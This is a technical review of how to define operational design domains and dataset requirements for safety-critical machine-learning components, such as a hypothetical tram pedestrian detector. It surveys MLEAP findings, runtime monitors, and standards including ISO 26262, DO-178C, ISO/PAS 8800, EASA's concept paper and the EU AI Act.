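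### What the MLEAP project found

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) describes what is probably the largest practical trial of such methods. It is the final report of a two-year project that Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out for EASA with European Union funding. They worked on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

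The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness. It sorted them into technical requirements (such as the intended level of performance), development processes (such as labelling), and other data qualities (such as balance). From more than 80 references, it then compiled a grid of methods worth testing. These included measures of entropy (roughly, how varied the data is), measures of which parts of a neural network the data activates, and a risk-based approach. The team tested the methods first on small datasets, then on larger ones it knew well, and finally on the aviation tasks.

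The team rejected few methods, but none was good enough to use alone. Most had been designed for other purposes, and none could isolate the effect of even some of the fifteen factors, so an expert still had to interpret the results. The methods gave usable information about tables and images but not about speech. According to the MLEAP Consortium, an objective estimate of completeness or representativeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of whatever the data describes. Statistics computed from the dataset alone cannot provide this information.

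The consortium therefore recommends using the operational design domain to decide what data to collect before training, and the trained model to find where the data needs adjusting afterwards. It also accepts that developers have to trade representativeness against coverage, because a model needs extra examples of rare cases. Developers should document why their balance between the two is acceptable. These conclusions are less exact than a formula, but the consortium reached them after trying the formulas on real aviation problems.

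### Computing the domain from the data

Christensen and colleagues start from the other end, as earlier sections mentioned, and compute the domain from recorded data. Each distinct recorded condition xᵢ becomes an anchor point. Any other condition x has an affinity αᵢ(x) to that anchor, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The overall affinity is

α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

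where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all anchors together. If x has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and almost none to the rest, then α(x) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Two fairly close neighbours therefore count for more than either would alone.

A condition x belongs to the domain if its affinity α(x) reaches a threshold. The researchers hold back some of the recordings and use them to choose a threshold that should exclude at most a set share, such as 10%, of similar conditions. For an aircraft collision avoidance system with 622,110 anchors, this gave a threshold of 0.9923, so a condition with an affinity of 0.8 would be outside the domain. Engineers can also supply conditions they know to be outside, and the program narrows the influence of nearby anchors until the affinity of each of these conditions falls below a chosen limit.

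The researchers tested the result on a million points already known to lie inside or outside the domain. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside belonged there, compared with 79% if it had accepted every point. At the calibrated threshold, however, it recognised only 59% of the points that were inside. For a second system, which gives horizontal advice, it recognised 46%. Large parts of the domain were missing from the recordings.

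The method excludes gaps in the data much better than the tightest boundary without dents does. When the researchers removed a region from the data, such a boundary wrongly included 54.7% of held-out points from that region, while their method included 4.2%. When they also marked the region as off limits, their method included only 0.55%. With sparse data in five dimensions, however, the computed domain overlapped the true one by at most 3% under the default setting and a fixed threshold. Another setting raised this to as much as 59%. The tram's domain also has five parameters, and one of them, posture, has no obvious distance between its values.

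Christensen and colleagues accept the main objection, that a domain computed from data inherits the data's omissions. They write that it will include any unsafe conditions that were recorded and leave out valid ones that weren't. They say their method should support expert descriptions rather than replace them. The computed domain also doesn't show how often conditions occur in the data, because the program merges repeated records before it draws the boundary.

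A team can write its domain first, then compute a second one from the data and compare the two. Any condition that appears only in the written domain is missing from the data. If a condition appears only in the computed domain, either the recordings of it are irrelevant or the experts forgot to include it. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a similar pair of measures by De Gelder and colleagues, one for how much of the operational design domain the recordings cover and one for how much of the recorded driving fits the defined scenarios.

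The 14 recordings in the tram's gap list are a conflict of the second kind. The written domain excludes people more than 30 metres away in fog because drivers must keep to 30 km/h. Suppose the speed logs show that two of the trams were doing 42 km/h. A tram at that speed needs about 51 metres to stop, so the exclusion depends on a rule that drivers do not always follow. The images alone would not have shown this problem. The operator can enforce the rule, or the team can put the 36 excluded combinations back. Comparing the two lists cannot reveal a condition missing from both, which is one reason to keep looking for missing conditions after the tram enters service.

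### Do human categories miss what matters to a network?

Ryan and McDermid raise a deeper objection to written domains in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety. People describe the world in terms of weather, roads and pedestrians, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers, so the conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may differ from those that are hard for the network. They give the example of a picture of street art that a detector labelled as a bus. They argue that relying too heavily on human categories creates false confidence, and that adding more data or more detail to the domain may only "plug a few more holes".

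Ryan and McDermid propose probing the trained model to find out where it really works. Engineers would then look for safeguards elsewhere in the system, and would retrain the model only if a gap was serious and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid admit that they do not know how feasible this is.

Some evidence supports them. Crossing direction unexpectedly mattered to the braking system that Bennaceur and colleagues tested. In their study of combinations, Stefani and colleagues also acknowledge that covering every input condition does not guarantee uniform coverage of the network's internal representation, where very different inputs may end up close together.

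Even so, the team needs a written domain, because hazards and operating rules are in human terms. An operator can suspend service in fog, but cannot give a driver an instruction about a region of a network's internal values. Ryan and McDermid recognise that someone would have to translate the model's representation of the domain into real-world terms, and their own procedure begins with a domain defined by people. The model's actual domain can also change each time the team retrains it, so it makes a poor standard for deciding what data to collect. The written domain defines where the detector has to work, which the team can compare with where interrogation suggests it does work.

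Testing a model based on its neuron activations also reveals failures that may never occur in reality. Sahu and Carlan generated images to activate combinations of neurons that their test set had never activated, and the model missed 98.33% of the stop signs in them. A team would have to establish whether a camera could produce those images before acting on such a result.

Ryan and McDermid cite the fatal Uber crash in Tempe as a consequence of the mismatch, but it supports a more modest conclusion. Although the software kept changing its classification of the woman, a better description of the domain in ordinary human terms would also have included people crossing the road away from marked crossings.

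### Finding new conditions in service

A runtime monitor can look for conditions outside the domain while the system is working. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared three kinds on a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- An operational design domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against the stated limits, using other sensors.
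- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges are unusual compared with the training images.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor checks whether values inside the network look like those it produced during correct detections.

Before training, the researchers compared the existing dataset with their domain and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) fell inside it. They discarded the rest. The check covered only position and angles, because the image records had no information about weather.

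They then tested the model on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in its training data. It made an error in about 20% of them under a fairly strict standard for locating the runway. The percentages below follow from their results.

| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% |
| Out of distribution | 20% | 19% |
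| Out of model scope | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Together the monitors caught about half the errors, but they also rejected 41% of all images, as the last column shows. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors. Only the monitor that used information from inside the model did clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

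The monitors were much better at detecting changed conditions. When the researchers added strong blur, brightness or noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, and in heavy artificial fog it rejected 95%. It failed on the mildest level of "frosted" blur, where it rejected 20% of images, about the same share as of clean images, although the model's error rate had risen from 20% to 27%.

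For a tram, this suggests using such a monitor first to record unusual images for the team to review, while the driver remains responsible for braking. A false alarm would then take a reviewer a few seconds to check instead of throwing passengers to the floor. The combination of monitors also matters, because examining the images can sometimes reveal a parameter nobody wrote down, which a monitor that checks only the written parameters cannot detect.

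### Turning a find into a controlled change

A flagged image may be a false alarm, a known condition that is rare in the data, a sign that somebody broke an operating rule, or something new. Suppose the monitor keeps saving images from two stops on cold mornings, in which steam from a damaged heating pipe hides people's legs. The visibility sensor at each stop is on the other side of the platform, where the air is clear, so the images are tagged "no precipitation or fog".

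*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a useful way to treat such a discovery. It builds on Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers record each counterargument, called a "defeater", and must either answer it or explicitly accept the remaining risk. "The detector was never tested in steam" is a defeater for the tram's safety case.

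The team could do so in this order:

1. **Reduce the immediate risk.** The operator limits trams to 15 km/h at the two stops, where they can then brake within about 8 metres. The team checks that this is enough for the distances at which people become visible.
2. **Revise the hazard analysis and the domain.** The team adds steam to a new numbered version of the domain, with the monitor's images as the source and the date of the first sighting.
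3. **Revise the dataset requirements.** A fifth weather value would add 108 combinations. Because steam occurs at only two stops, the team instead requires 299 separate test encounters in steam overall. If the detector misses nobody, this supports a limit of 1% for steam as a whole, but not for each posture or distance.
4. **Collect and label the data.** The crew records new encounters for training and testing, on different days, and someone searches the existing images for steam that the tags missed.
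5. **Retrain and repeat all the tests.** The detector may improve in steam and get worse in snow, so testing only the new condition would be unsafe.
6. **Approve the change.** The person responsible for the safety case closes the defeater, and the operator lifts the speed limit.

The MLEAP Consortium's development process similarly has developers return to earlier steps. If a trained model misses its targets, they go back to the data, and if the requirements on the whole system change after deployment, they repeat the earlier checks.

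Sometimes the best correction is to change the physical environment instead of the dataset. The city could repair the pipe in a week, while recording 299 people in steam might take all winter. The team should still keep the steam entry in the domain until it knows whether steam occurs elsewhere on the line, and the saved images will help the monitor's reviewers recognise it next time.

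## What safety standards ask for on data and its domain

The steam example ended with numbered versions, repeated tests and a named person who approves the change, much as safety standards have required for ordinary software for decades. The standards cover the data a component learns from in much less detail, and the part of the world that data must represent in even less.

Three safety standards serve as models. ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers electronics in road vehicles. DO-178C covers aircraft software. The American body RTCA published it in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issued it as ED-12C. EN 50128, also from 2011, covers railway software. In 2023 CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, merged it with the standard for software on board trains to form EN 50716, which is the natural choice for the invented tram's detector.

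### Four demands on ordinary software

All three standards require more work when the risk is higher. EN 50128 uses safety integrity levels from 0 to 4, with 4 the strictest. DO-178C uses levels from A to E, with A for software whose failure would be catastrophic. Level A has 71 objectives, and level D has 26.

ISO 26262 also uses letters, but in the opposite order, from A up to D. The level comes from a table of severity (S), exposure (E) and controllability (C). Adding the three ratings gives the same answer as the table:

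S + E + C

A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Exposure depends on the domain, so the level does too, even though the standard was not meant for machine learning. In the standard's guidance, exposure is 4 if the situation takes up more than 10% of operating time, and 3 if it takes up 1% to 10%. Suppose a car's detector may miss a child at night in rain, with severity and controllability both rated 3. If night rain takes up 20% of driving time, the total is 10 and the level is D. If an engineer wrongly estimates the share at 2%, the total is 9 and the level is C, so the project does less work on that hazard.

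Second, the standards require traceability. Under DO-178C, engineers refine high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough to code from, and they link each requirement to its code and tests. They then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, a rule that unlocks reverse thrust when both the left and right gear are loaded needs three tests: both gear loaded, only the left loaded, and only the right loaded. Code that no requirement-based test reaches is suspect because it may do something no requirement calls for.

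The other two demands are independent checking and version control. Someone other than the author must check the more critical work, and EN 50128 also requires an independent assessor. Every requirement, program and test result must have a version number, and when one changes, the team must work out what else the change affects.

### Where the demands assume written code

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe machine learning as a way to develop functions inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements. DO-178C's second demand fits such functions badly, as a single layer of a neural network shows. The code for a typical layer computes

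y = max(0, W·x + b)

where x is the layer's input and the numbers in W and b come from training. An engineer can trace this line to a requirement to "compute the layer", but the same line would appear in a program that recognises cats. Retraining changes W and b, and so changes what the detector recognises, without altering the code at all.

Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. One image of an empty track runs every line, and usually both branches of the maximum, since some of the sums are positive and others negative. Coverage can then reach 100% even though nobody has tested the detector on a person. DO-178C still works for the program that runs the trained model, where an ordinary coding error could be just as dangerous, but it has nothing equivalent for the numbers in the model.

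Picard and colleagues explain that a learned component's logic comes from data, whereas in a classical system the code describes the logic, and engineers can prove some properties from the code alone. Data in a classical system, such as a sensor reading, a calibration setting or a navigation database, can still strongly influence the system's behaviour.

SAE International, which writes engineering standards for vehicles and aircraft, set up a joint committee with EUROCAE in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) lists the committee's concerns and describes what a new standard would have to provide. The committee concluded that existing aeronautical standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

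EN 50128 mentions AI only briefly. As Picard and colleagues read it, the standard treats AI as a possible way to predict and correct faults and to decide on maintenance, and only for systems at level 0. These tasks are different in kind from stopping a tram for a person on the track.

### Data standards that predate machine learning

Aviation has certified data for a long time, because a wrong runway position in a navigation database can be as dangerous as a wrong line of code. The relevant standard is DO-200B, which RTCA published in 2015 and which EUROCAE calls ED-76A. Picard and colleagues divide its demands into three groups:

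- **Data quality requirements** cover accuracy, resolution, traceability, timeliness, completeness, format and confidence that nothing has corrupted the data.
- **Data processing requirements** cover the procedure, version control, staff competence, the qualification of tools, and cybersecurity.
- **Quality management requirements** cover the reviews and audits that check the first two.

DO-200B governs what happens to data between its origin and its use, but it does not specify what the data should contain. This hardly matters for a navigation database, because the function that uses the data determines its content. For example, the accuracy needed for a runway's position follows from the accuracy needed for the aircraft's path and from the algorithm that calculates that path. Completeness is also easy to define, because a requirement such as "all runways and taxiways of all airports in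 France" describes a list that someone can check.

EN 50128 has a similar chapter on the data that configures a railway application, such as the track layout. The data must be "complete, correct and compatible with each other and with the application". The standard highly recommends formal proof for the two highest levels. For example, because a map of track sections is finite and well organised, a program can prove that no section is cut off from the rest.

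Training images have neither advantage. A tram's camera can capture endless different views, so completeness has to be judged statistically, and a label's accuracy affects the tram's safety through an algorithm that is itself derived from the data. Picard and colleagues still consider the general approach of both standards applicable. They kept the headings of DO-200B for their own dataset standard and added new ones, such as representativeness and labelling. A team that already follows DO-200B therefore has a good system for managing data, but still has to find out elsewhere which data it needs.

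### Harm without a fault

On a sunny morning after rain, the tram's detector can miss a person because of glare from the rails, even when the camera works perfectly and the software has no errors. ISO 26262 doesn't cover this case because it deals with malfunctions. ISO published ISO 21448 in 2022 for such cases. Engineers usually call it SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality".

The standard distinguishes a performance limit (the detector works poorly in glare) from a triggering condition (low sun on wet rails), which turns the limit into dangerous behaviour. It sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. They should reduce the unknown ones by searching for them with methods such as analysis, simulation and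 driving in traffic. They must then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO 21448 comes much closer to domain definition than anything in ISO 26262. Developers have to specify the vehicle's operational domain, and a list of triggering conditions is a good source of parameters for it. But the standard does not extend to the dataset. Picard and colleagues examined the preliminary version that preceded the 2022 standard and found that it stayed at the level of the whole system, apart from a general remark that developers should consider unintended bias and distortion when collecting data. A tram team could use the standard to discover that glare matters, but would still have to decide how many images of glare to record.

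### ISO/PAS 8800 and the dataset lifecycle

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a form ISO uses when an industry needs a document before there is enough agreement for a full standard. ISO can keep a document in this form for at most six years, so by 2030 it will have to withdraw the rules carmakers are using or change their status.

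Its main addition is a lifecycle for datasets, modelled on the software lifecycle. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, written by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, follows the stages in order: requirements, design, implementation, safety analysis, verification and validation, and maintenance. The safety analysis treats a gap in the data as a possible cause of an accident, just as engineers treat a failed component.

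The Qualcomm engineers don't make the comparison themselves, but the industry practice they describe differs from this lifecycle. Many developers run a "data flywheel", in which cars in service flag wrong predictions, people or programs correct the labels, and the developers retrain the model and send it back to the cars. By early 2026 Tesla had collected more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving. A company could run such a loop for years without writing down a domain, because a failure is enough reason to add an image. Under the dataset lifecycle, the image must also meet a requirement. The two approaches are compatible if the team treats a flagged failure as a reason to revise the requirements, as the tram team did with the steam.

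ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a defined input space, and dataset requirements have to follow from the AI system's safety requirements, but it gives no procedure for defining that space. The Qualcomm engineers say existing standards offer "high-level guidance" and present their own measurable requirements as a way to fill the gap. They have an interest in finding a gap, but the tram team would notice it too as soon as it tried to choose its parameters.

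### EASA's objectives

EASA's concept paper contains the most detailed demands on the domain in any of these documents. Issue 02, from March 2024, is the last finished edition. It covers models that no longer learn once EASA has approved them, in systems that assist people or work with them. These objectives bear most directly on the domain and the data:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
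|---|---|
| CO-04 | Describe how people will operate the system, including its operational domain, limitations and assumptions |
| DA-03 | Define the parameters of the ML operational design domain and trace them to the operational domain where they correspond |
| DA-04 | Write data quality requirements for all training, validation and test data |
| DA-07 | Validate these requirements |
| DA-08 | Pass requirements that arise during learning back to the system's safety assessment |
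| DM-01 | Collect data in accordance with the ML operational design domain |

In the notes under the objectives, EASA asks that the operational domain record where one parameter's range depends on another, and that it include both normal scenarios and those in which the system does not perform as expected. For DA-04, EASA starts from the older list in DO-200B. It also expects stricter data requirements where failure would have worse consequences. A low-risk application might, for instance, be allowed some overlap between training and test data. For DA-07, EASA expects experts to review whether the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies are correct and complete.

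In the flight-envelope example, the model's limit at sea level came from a shortage of data, not from a requirement on the aircraft. Under DA-08, the engineers would have to report this limit to the people responsible for the safety assessment, who know which airports the aircraft will use.

EASA is much less specific about method. It suggests that a team could stop refining the domain when the model reaches some of its performance targets. This criterion is weak on its own, because a model can reach every target on a domain that omits wheelchair users, and the team would then stop looking for what is missing. An expert review under DA-07 might catch the omission, but the reviewers forget the same things as the experts who wrote the list.

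EASA says the parameters themselves should be "the outcome of relevant industry standards", and its advice on data quality also awaits progress in those standards. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* proposes its own set of processes for this reason. EASA also warns that current technology may be unable to meet some of the objectives.

### The standard that aviation is waiting for

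The joint committee that wrote the 2021 statement of concerns is drafting the industry standard, ED-324, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment from August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides presented that August, SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and the date may move again.

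The title has also changed. The consultation draft was a process standard for products "implementing AI", while the current title refers to considerations for developing and assuring systems and equipment "implemented with Machine Learning". The narrower title is more accurate, since EASA's concept paper also began with machine learning and left other kinds of AI for later.

Fateh Kaakai of Thales, one of the two chairs of EUROCAE's working group, developed the six categories of data from the flight-envelope example with colleagues. EASA asks applicants to pay attention to the same categories under objective DA-03. Once published, ED-324 will therefore probably call for a domain made of parameters, ranges and dependencies, with data classified by its position relative to the boundary. It is less certain that the standard will explain how to find the parameters, which must be known before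 the data can be classified.

For now, EASA refers applicants to a standard that is still a draft. An applicant can agree on a method with EASA for a particular project, as often happens in aviation with new technology. But two applicants may then define their domains in ways that are hard to compare.

### What became of EASA's rulemaking proposal

EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 to turn the concept paper's guidance into rules. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Its topics include the operational domain, according to a flight-training manager quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

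The proposal has not become law. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA's rulemaking system still showed the proposal as awaiting responses to them, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal is supposed to apply the general specifications to each branch of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date, but the status paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September listed only the first proposal. EASA expects the rulemaking to affect its regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers, aerodromes and air taxis, among others.

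EASA released a Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper in its current programme. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules) and advanced automation, in which the human user may be somewhere else or not involved at all. Advanced automation makes the domain more important, because there may be nobody in the cockpit to notice that the aircraft has left it.

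### A technical report and a space handbook

In January 2024, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety and AI systems that applies to any industry. It sorts AI technologies into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class. They are not enough for the second, but engineers can identify the required properties and methods to achieve them. For the third, nobody knows a sufficient set of methods. A deep network like the tram's detector would be in the second class at best.

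The report discusses how hard it is to specify a system for a complex environment, which is the same problem as defining a dataset's domain. As a technical report, it contains no requirements, so there is nothing for a project to comply with. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, is meant to contain requirements, but ISO and IEC were still drafting it in 2025.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes standards for the European Space Agency and its partners, published a machine learning handbook, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A, in November 2024. It gives guidelines for building and verifying learned functions. ECSS handbooks are advisory, so this one does not require teams to define a domain or to use a particular method. Space projects face an unusual difficulty because a team may have to train a model for a place from which nobody has images.

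### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, a law in force since 1 August 2024, requires data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Training data from dry streets in one country would probably not meet this requirement for a detector used in a snowy city.

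A less noticed provision of the article requires developers to formulate their assumptions about what the data is "supposed to measure and represent". This is nearly the definition of a dataset domain, although the article never uses the term "operational design domain". Developers must also identify gaps in the data and say how they will deal with them. The Act doesn't specify the level of detail, so a lenient reader might accept a single sentence about "urban traffic in Europe".

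These duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) covers other new rules under the Act that started on 2 December 2026, but these do not include the data duties.

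Even then, Article 10 will not apply directly to most vehicles. The Act lists cars, mainline trains and drones separately and leaves them almost entirely to their own sector laws. Articles 102 to 109 amend those laws so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account whenever it writes new rules on AI safety components. Article 108 does this for aviation, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to it. Carmakers will therefore have to comply with the content of Article 10 only once it appears, possibly in different words, in the rules for approving new vehicle types.

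The invented tram does not clearly fit any of these arrangements. The railway law on the separate list is the interoperability directive, which excludes trams. The Act's own list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, but that wording suits a system that controls traffic lights better than one that brakes a tram. The operator would need a lawyer to settle the question. Whichever law applies, the team needs a written domain for its safety case. None of the documents discussed here was written for machine learning on rails, so the team would have to take its software process from EN 50716 and the rest from documents written for cars and aircraft.

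### The documents compared

| Document | Does it ask for a domain definition? | Does it prescribe a method? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Operating situations of the vehicle, for hazard analysis | Not for datasets | Second edition, 2018 |
| DO-178C (aircraft) | No | No | Published 2011 |
| EN 50128 and EN 50716 (railways) | No, only complete and correct configuration data | Formal proof highly recommended for configuration data at the top levels | Published 2011; successor published 2023 |
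| ISO 21448 (cars) | Yes, for the vehicle, with triggering conditions | For finding hazardous scenarios, not for specifying data | Published 2022 |
| DO-200B (aeronautical data) | No | For handling data, not for choosing it | Published 2015 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in cars) | Yes, as a defined input space | A dataset lifecycle, but no method for the domain | Published December 2024 |
| EASA concept paper | Yes, at two levels, with ranges and dependencies | No, it defers to industry standards | Issue 02 from March 2024; Issue 03 proposed June 2026 |
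| NPA 2025-07 (aviation) | The operational domain is among its topics | Open until EASA settles the text | Comments closed March 2026; replies still awaited in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (aviation) | Probably, as parameters and ranges | Open until publication | Draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (any industry) | Discusses the problem without requirements | No | Published January 2024; successor in draft in 2025 |
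| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A (space) | Advice only | No | Published November 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Not by name, but data must suit its setting of use | No | In force; high-risk duties start December 2027 and August 2028 |

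## Judging a domain-definition process against a standard

No single standard tells the tram team how to define its domain, so nobody can judge the team's process by ticking off one document. An assessor has to collect demands from several standards and decide what each means for a learned component before looking for evidence. The work has four steps:

1. **List the demands.** Note the edition of each standard and give every demand its own row. EASA's objective DA-03, for example, contains two demands: define the parameters of the ML operational design domain, and trace them to the operational domain. A team can do the first without the second.
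2. **Decide whether each one applies.** It may apply as written, apply after adaptation, or not apply.
3. **Point to the evidence.** Name the document, its version and the page. "Our quality process covers this" is not evidence.
4. **Record the gaps.** If a demand has no evidence, the team can usually repair that. If a risk has no matching demand in any standard, the team has to deal with it in the safety case.

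The second step is the easiest to abuse, because a team short of time can declare an awkward demand inapplicable. To prevent this, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, suggest writing requirements in terms of a technique's purpose. Under ISO 26262, for example, programmers should not use one variable name for several things. A neural network has no variable names, but the rule is meant to prevent confusion that hides errors, and a domain description can cause the same confusion. If a data supplier measures "occlusion" against the person alone instead of the tram team's labelled box, the two datasets will have different occlusion values for anyone carrying a mattress. An assessor who asks about the rule's purpose might find this mismatch.

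### Who gives the verdict

Three parties can fill in the same table, and their verdicts carry different weight. In an author's own mapping, the developers of a method or dataset state which demands they believe they have met. This is useful preparation, but authors already know what their vague sentences were supposed to mean, whereas an independent assessor can judge only what is written.

A certification decision comes from an authority that can legally keep a product out of service, such as EASA for aircraft in Europe. The authority judges the whole product, so a project can fail even with an excellent domain description. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report from the US Federal Aviation Administration, notes continuing uncertainty about how to certify machine learning systems with confidence.

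Researchers wrote the two most detailed published examples. The first assesses a standard without applying it to a project, and the second is an author's own mapping.

### Going through ISO 26262 clause by clause

Salay and Czarnecki examined every requirement in the software part (Part 6) of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. They restated each affected requirement, interpreted it for supervised learning, judged how far it applied, and adapted it where they could. Where the standard had nothing suitable, they wrote a new requirement. They assumed that machine learning would implement single components within an architecture designed by people.

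Their summary covers 14 existing requirements that machine learning affects and 12 new ones. They describe applicability in phrases rather than fixed grades, but the 14 fall roughly into three groups:

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Applies, sometimes with new difficulties | 5 | Detecting and handling errors; testing in an environment close to the real one |
| Applies after adaptation | 6 | Writing safety requirements; deriving test cases; measuring structural coverage |
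| Mostly or entirely inapplicable | 3 | Choosing a programming language; coding guidelines; design rules such as "no recursions" |
| New | 12 | Verifying the dataset against its requirements; checking why a test passed |

The 2017 paper reports that about 40% of the standard's techniques for individual software units do not apply, which is a less favourable figure. The two results are compatible because one requirement can list many techniques. For example, the requirement on design rules, which does not apply, lists ten.

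Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much of the standard's checking survives when a component has no complete specification, or when nobody can interpret how it works. For each risk level they calculated

S = Σ C(m) · R(m) / Σ R(m)

where C(m) is 1 if method m still works and 0 if it does not. R(m) is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Averaged over the four levels, the scores are:

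| Situation | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, uninterpretable model | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means methods such as inspecting the design. The testing column is more relevant to a dataset. A missing specification rules out about half of the testing methods, while an uninterpretable model rules out almost none, which is a good reason to write down as much of the specification as possible, even if nobody can explain the network. However, the tram's detector lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable model, and the report doesn't score that combination. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods still work.

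### Extending the test rules to the whole dataset

Two of the adaptations directly concern the domain. ISO 26262 requires software safety requirements for every function whose failure could violate a higher-level safety requirement. Nobody can write a complete set for a concept such as "pedestrian". Salay and Czarnecki therefore ask for the strongest partial specification of behaviour that the team can write, and a specification of the data for training, validation and testing. Reviewers must check that the two specifications together adequately cover the component's inputs.

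The second adaptation concerns test cases. ISO 26262 lists four methods for deriving them, and Salay and Czarnecki apply all four to the requirements for the entire dataset. For the invented tram, this could mean the following:

| Method | In ordinary software | In the tram's dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of requirements | Tests for each requirement | Encounters for each hazard in the record |
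| Equivalence classes | A value from each group that the program should treat alike | Encounters from each band of light, weather and distance |
| Boundary values | Values at the edges of each group | People close to 10, 30 and 75 metres away |
| Error guessing | Inputs that experienced testers expect to fail | Low sun on wet rails |

They also want higher-risk inputs to be better represented, so that the error rate is lower where errors are more dangerous.

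The equivalence classes need more care than the other three methods. A programmer who writes one rule for all speeds below 30 km/h has reason to expect the program to treat 12 and 20 km/h alike. A neural network may treat two images from the same speed range differently, so the tram team needs hundreds of encounters in a class where a programmer might need one.

Salay and Czarnecki conclude that under ISO 26262, every failure on the test set is serious and needs careful assessment, whatever the risk level. Engineers accept a very low failure rate in hardware because they cannot eliminate random faults, but they can correct every software error they know about. The tram team's statistical limit, by contrast, allows some misses. Under one of the formulas the team considered, 16 misses in 3,200 encounters would satisfy a limit of 1%. An assessor following ISO 26262 would still ask about each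 of the 16, and should, because the misses may reveal a gap in the domain description. If nine of the people missed were wearing rain ponchos, the description probably lacks an entry for ponchos.

One of the new requirements is that the team check why tests passed, as well as why others failed. A detector can pass for the wrong reason, for example by recognizing track workers' reflective vests rather than the workers themselves.

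### What later standards have added

The 2017 paper recommended that ISO 26262 recognise harm that occurs without a malfunction. By 2026, ISO 21448 covered such harm, and ISO/PAS 8800 and EASA's concept paper had filled the gap on data requirements.

Rabe still finds no explicit support for dataset management in ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, but does not discuss ISO/PAS 8800, where a carmaker would now look for such support. The largest remaining gap is the lack of a method for finding the parameters.

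### A framework from the German Aerospace Center

Friedrich Werner and colleagues propose such a method for aviation in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*. They chose seven of EASA's objectives and arranged the work into five steps, each using the results of the earlier ones. Rabe counts 72 objectives in EASA's publications, so the framework covers about a tenth of them.

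| Step | Result | EASA objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept of operations | A description of the users, their goals and tasks, and typical scenarios | CO-01, CO-02, CO-04 |
| 2. Operational domain | A table of conditions for the whole system | CO-04 |
| 3. Functional decomposition | A tree of functions, and a system diagram that marks the learned parts | CO-06 |
| 4. ML operational design domain | A second table, for each learned component | DA-03 |
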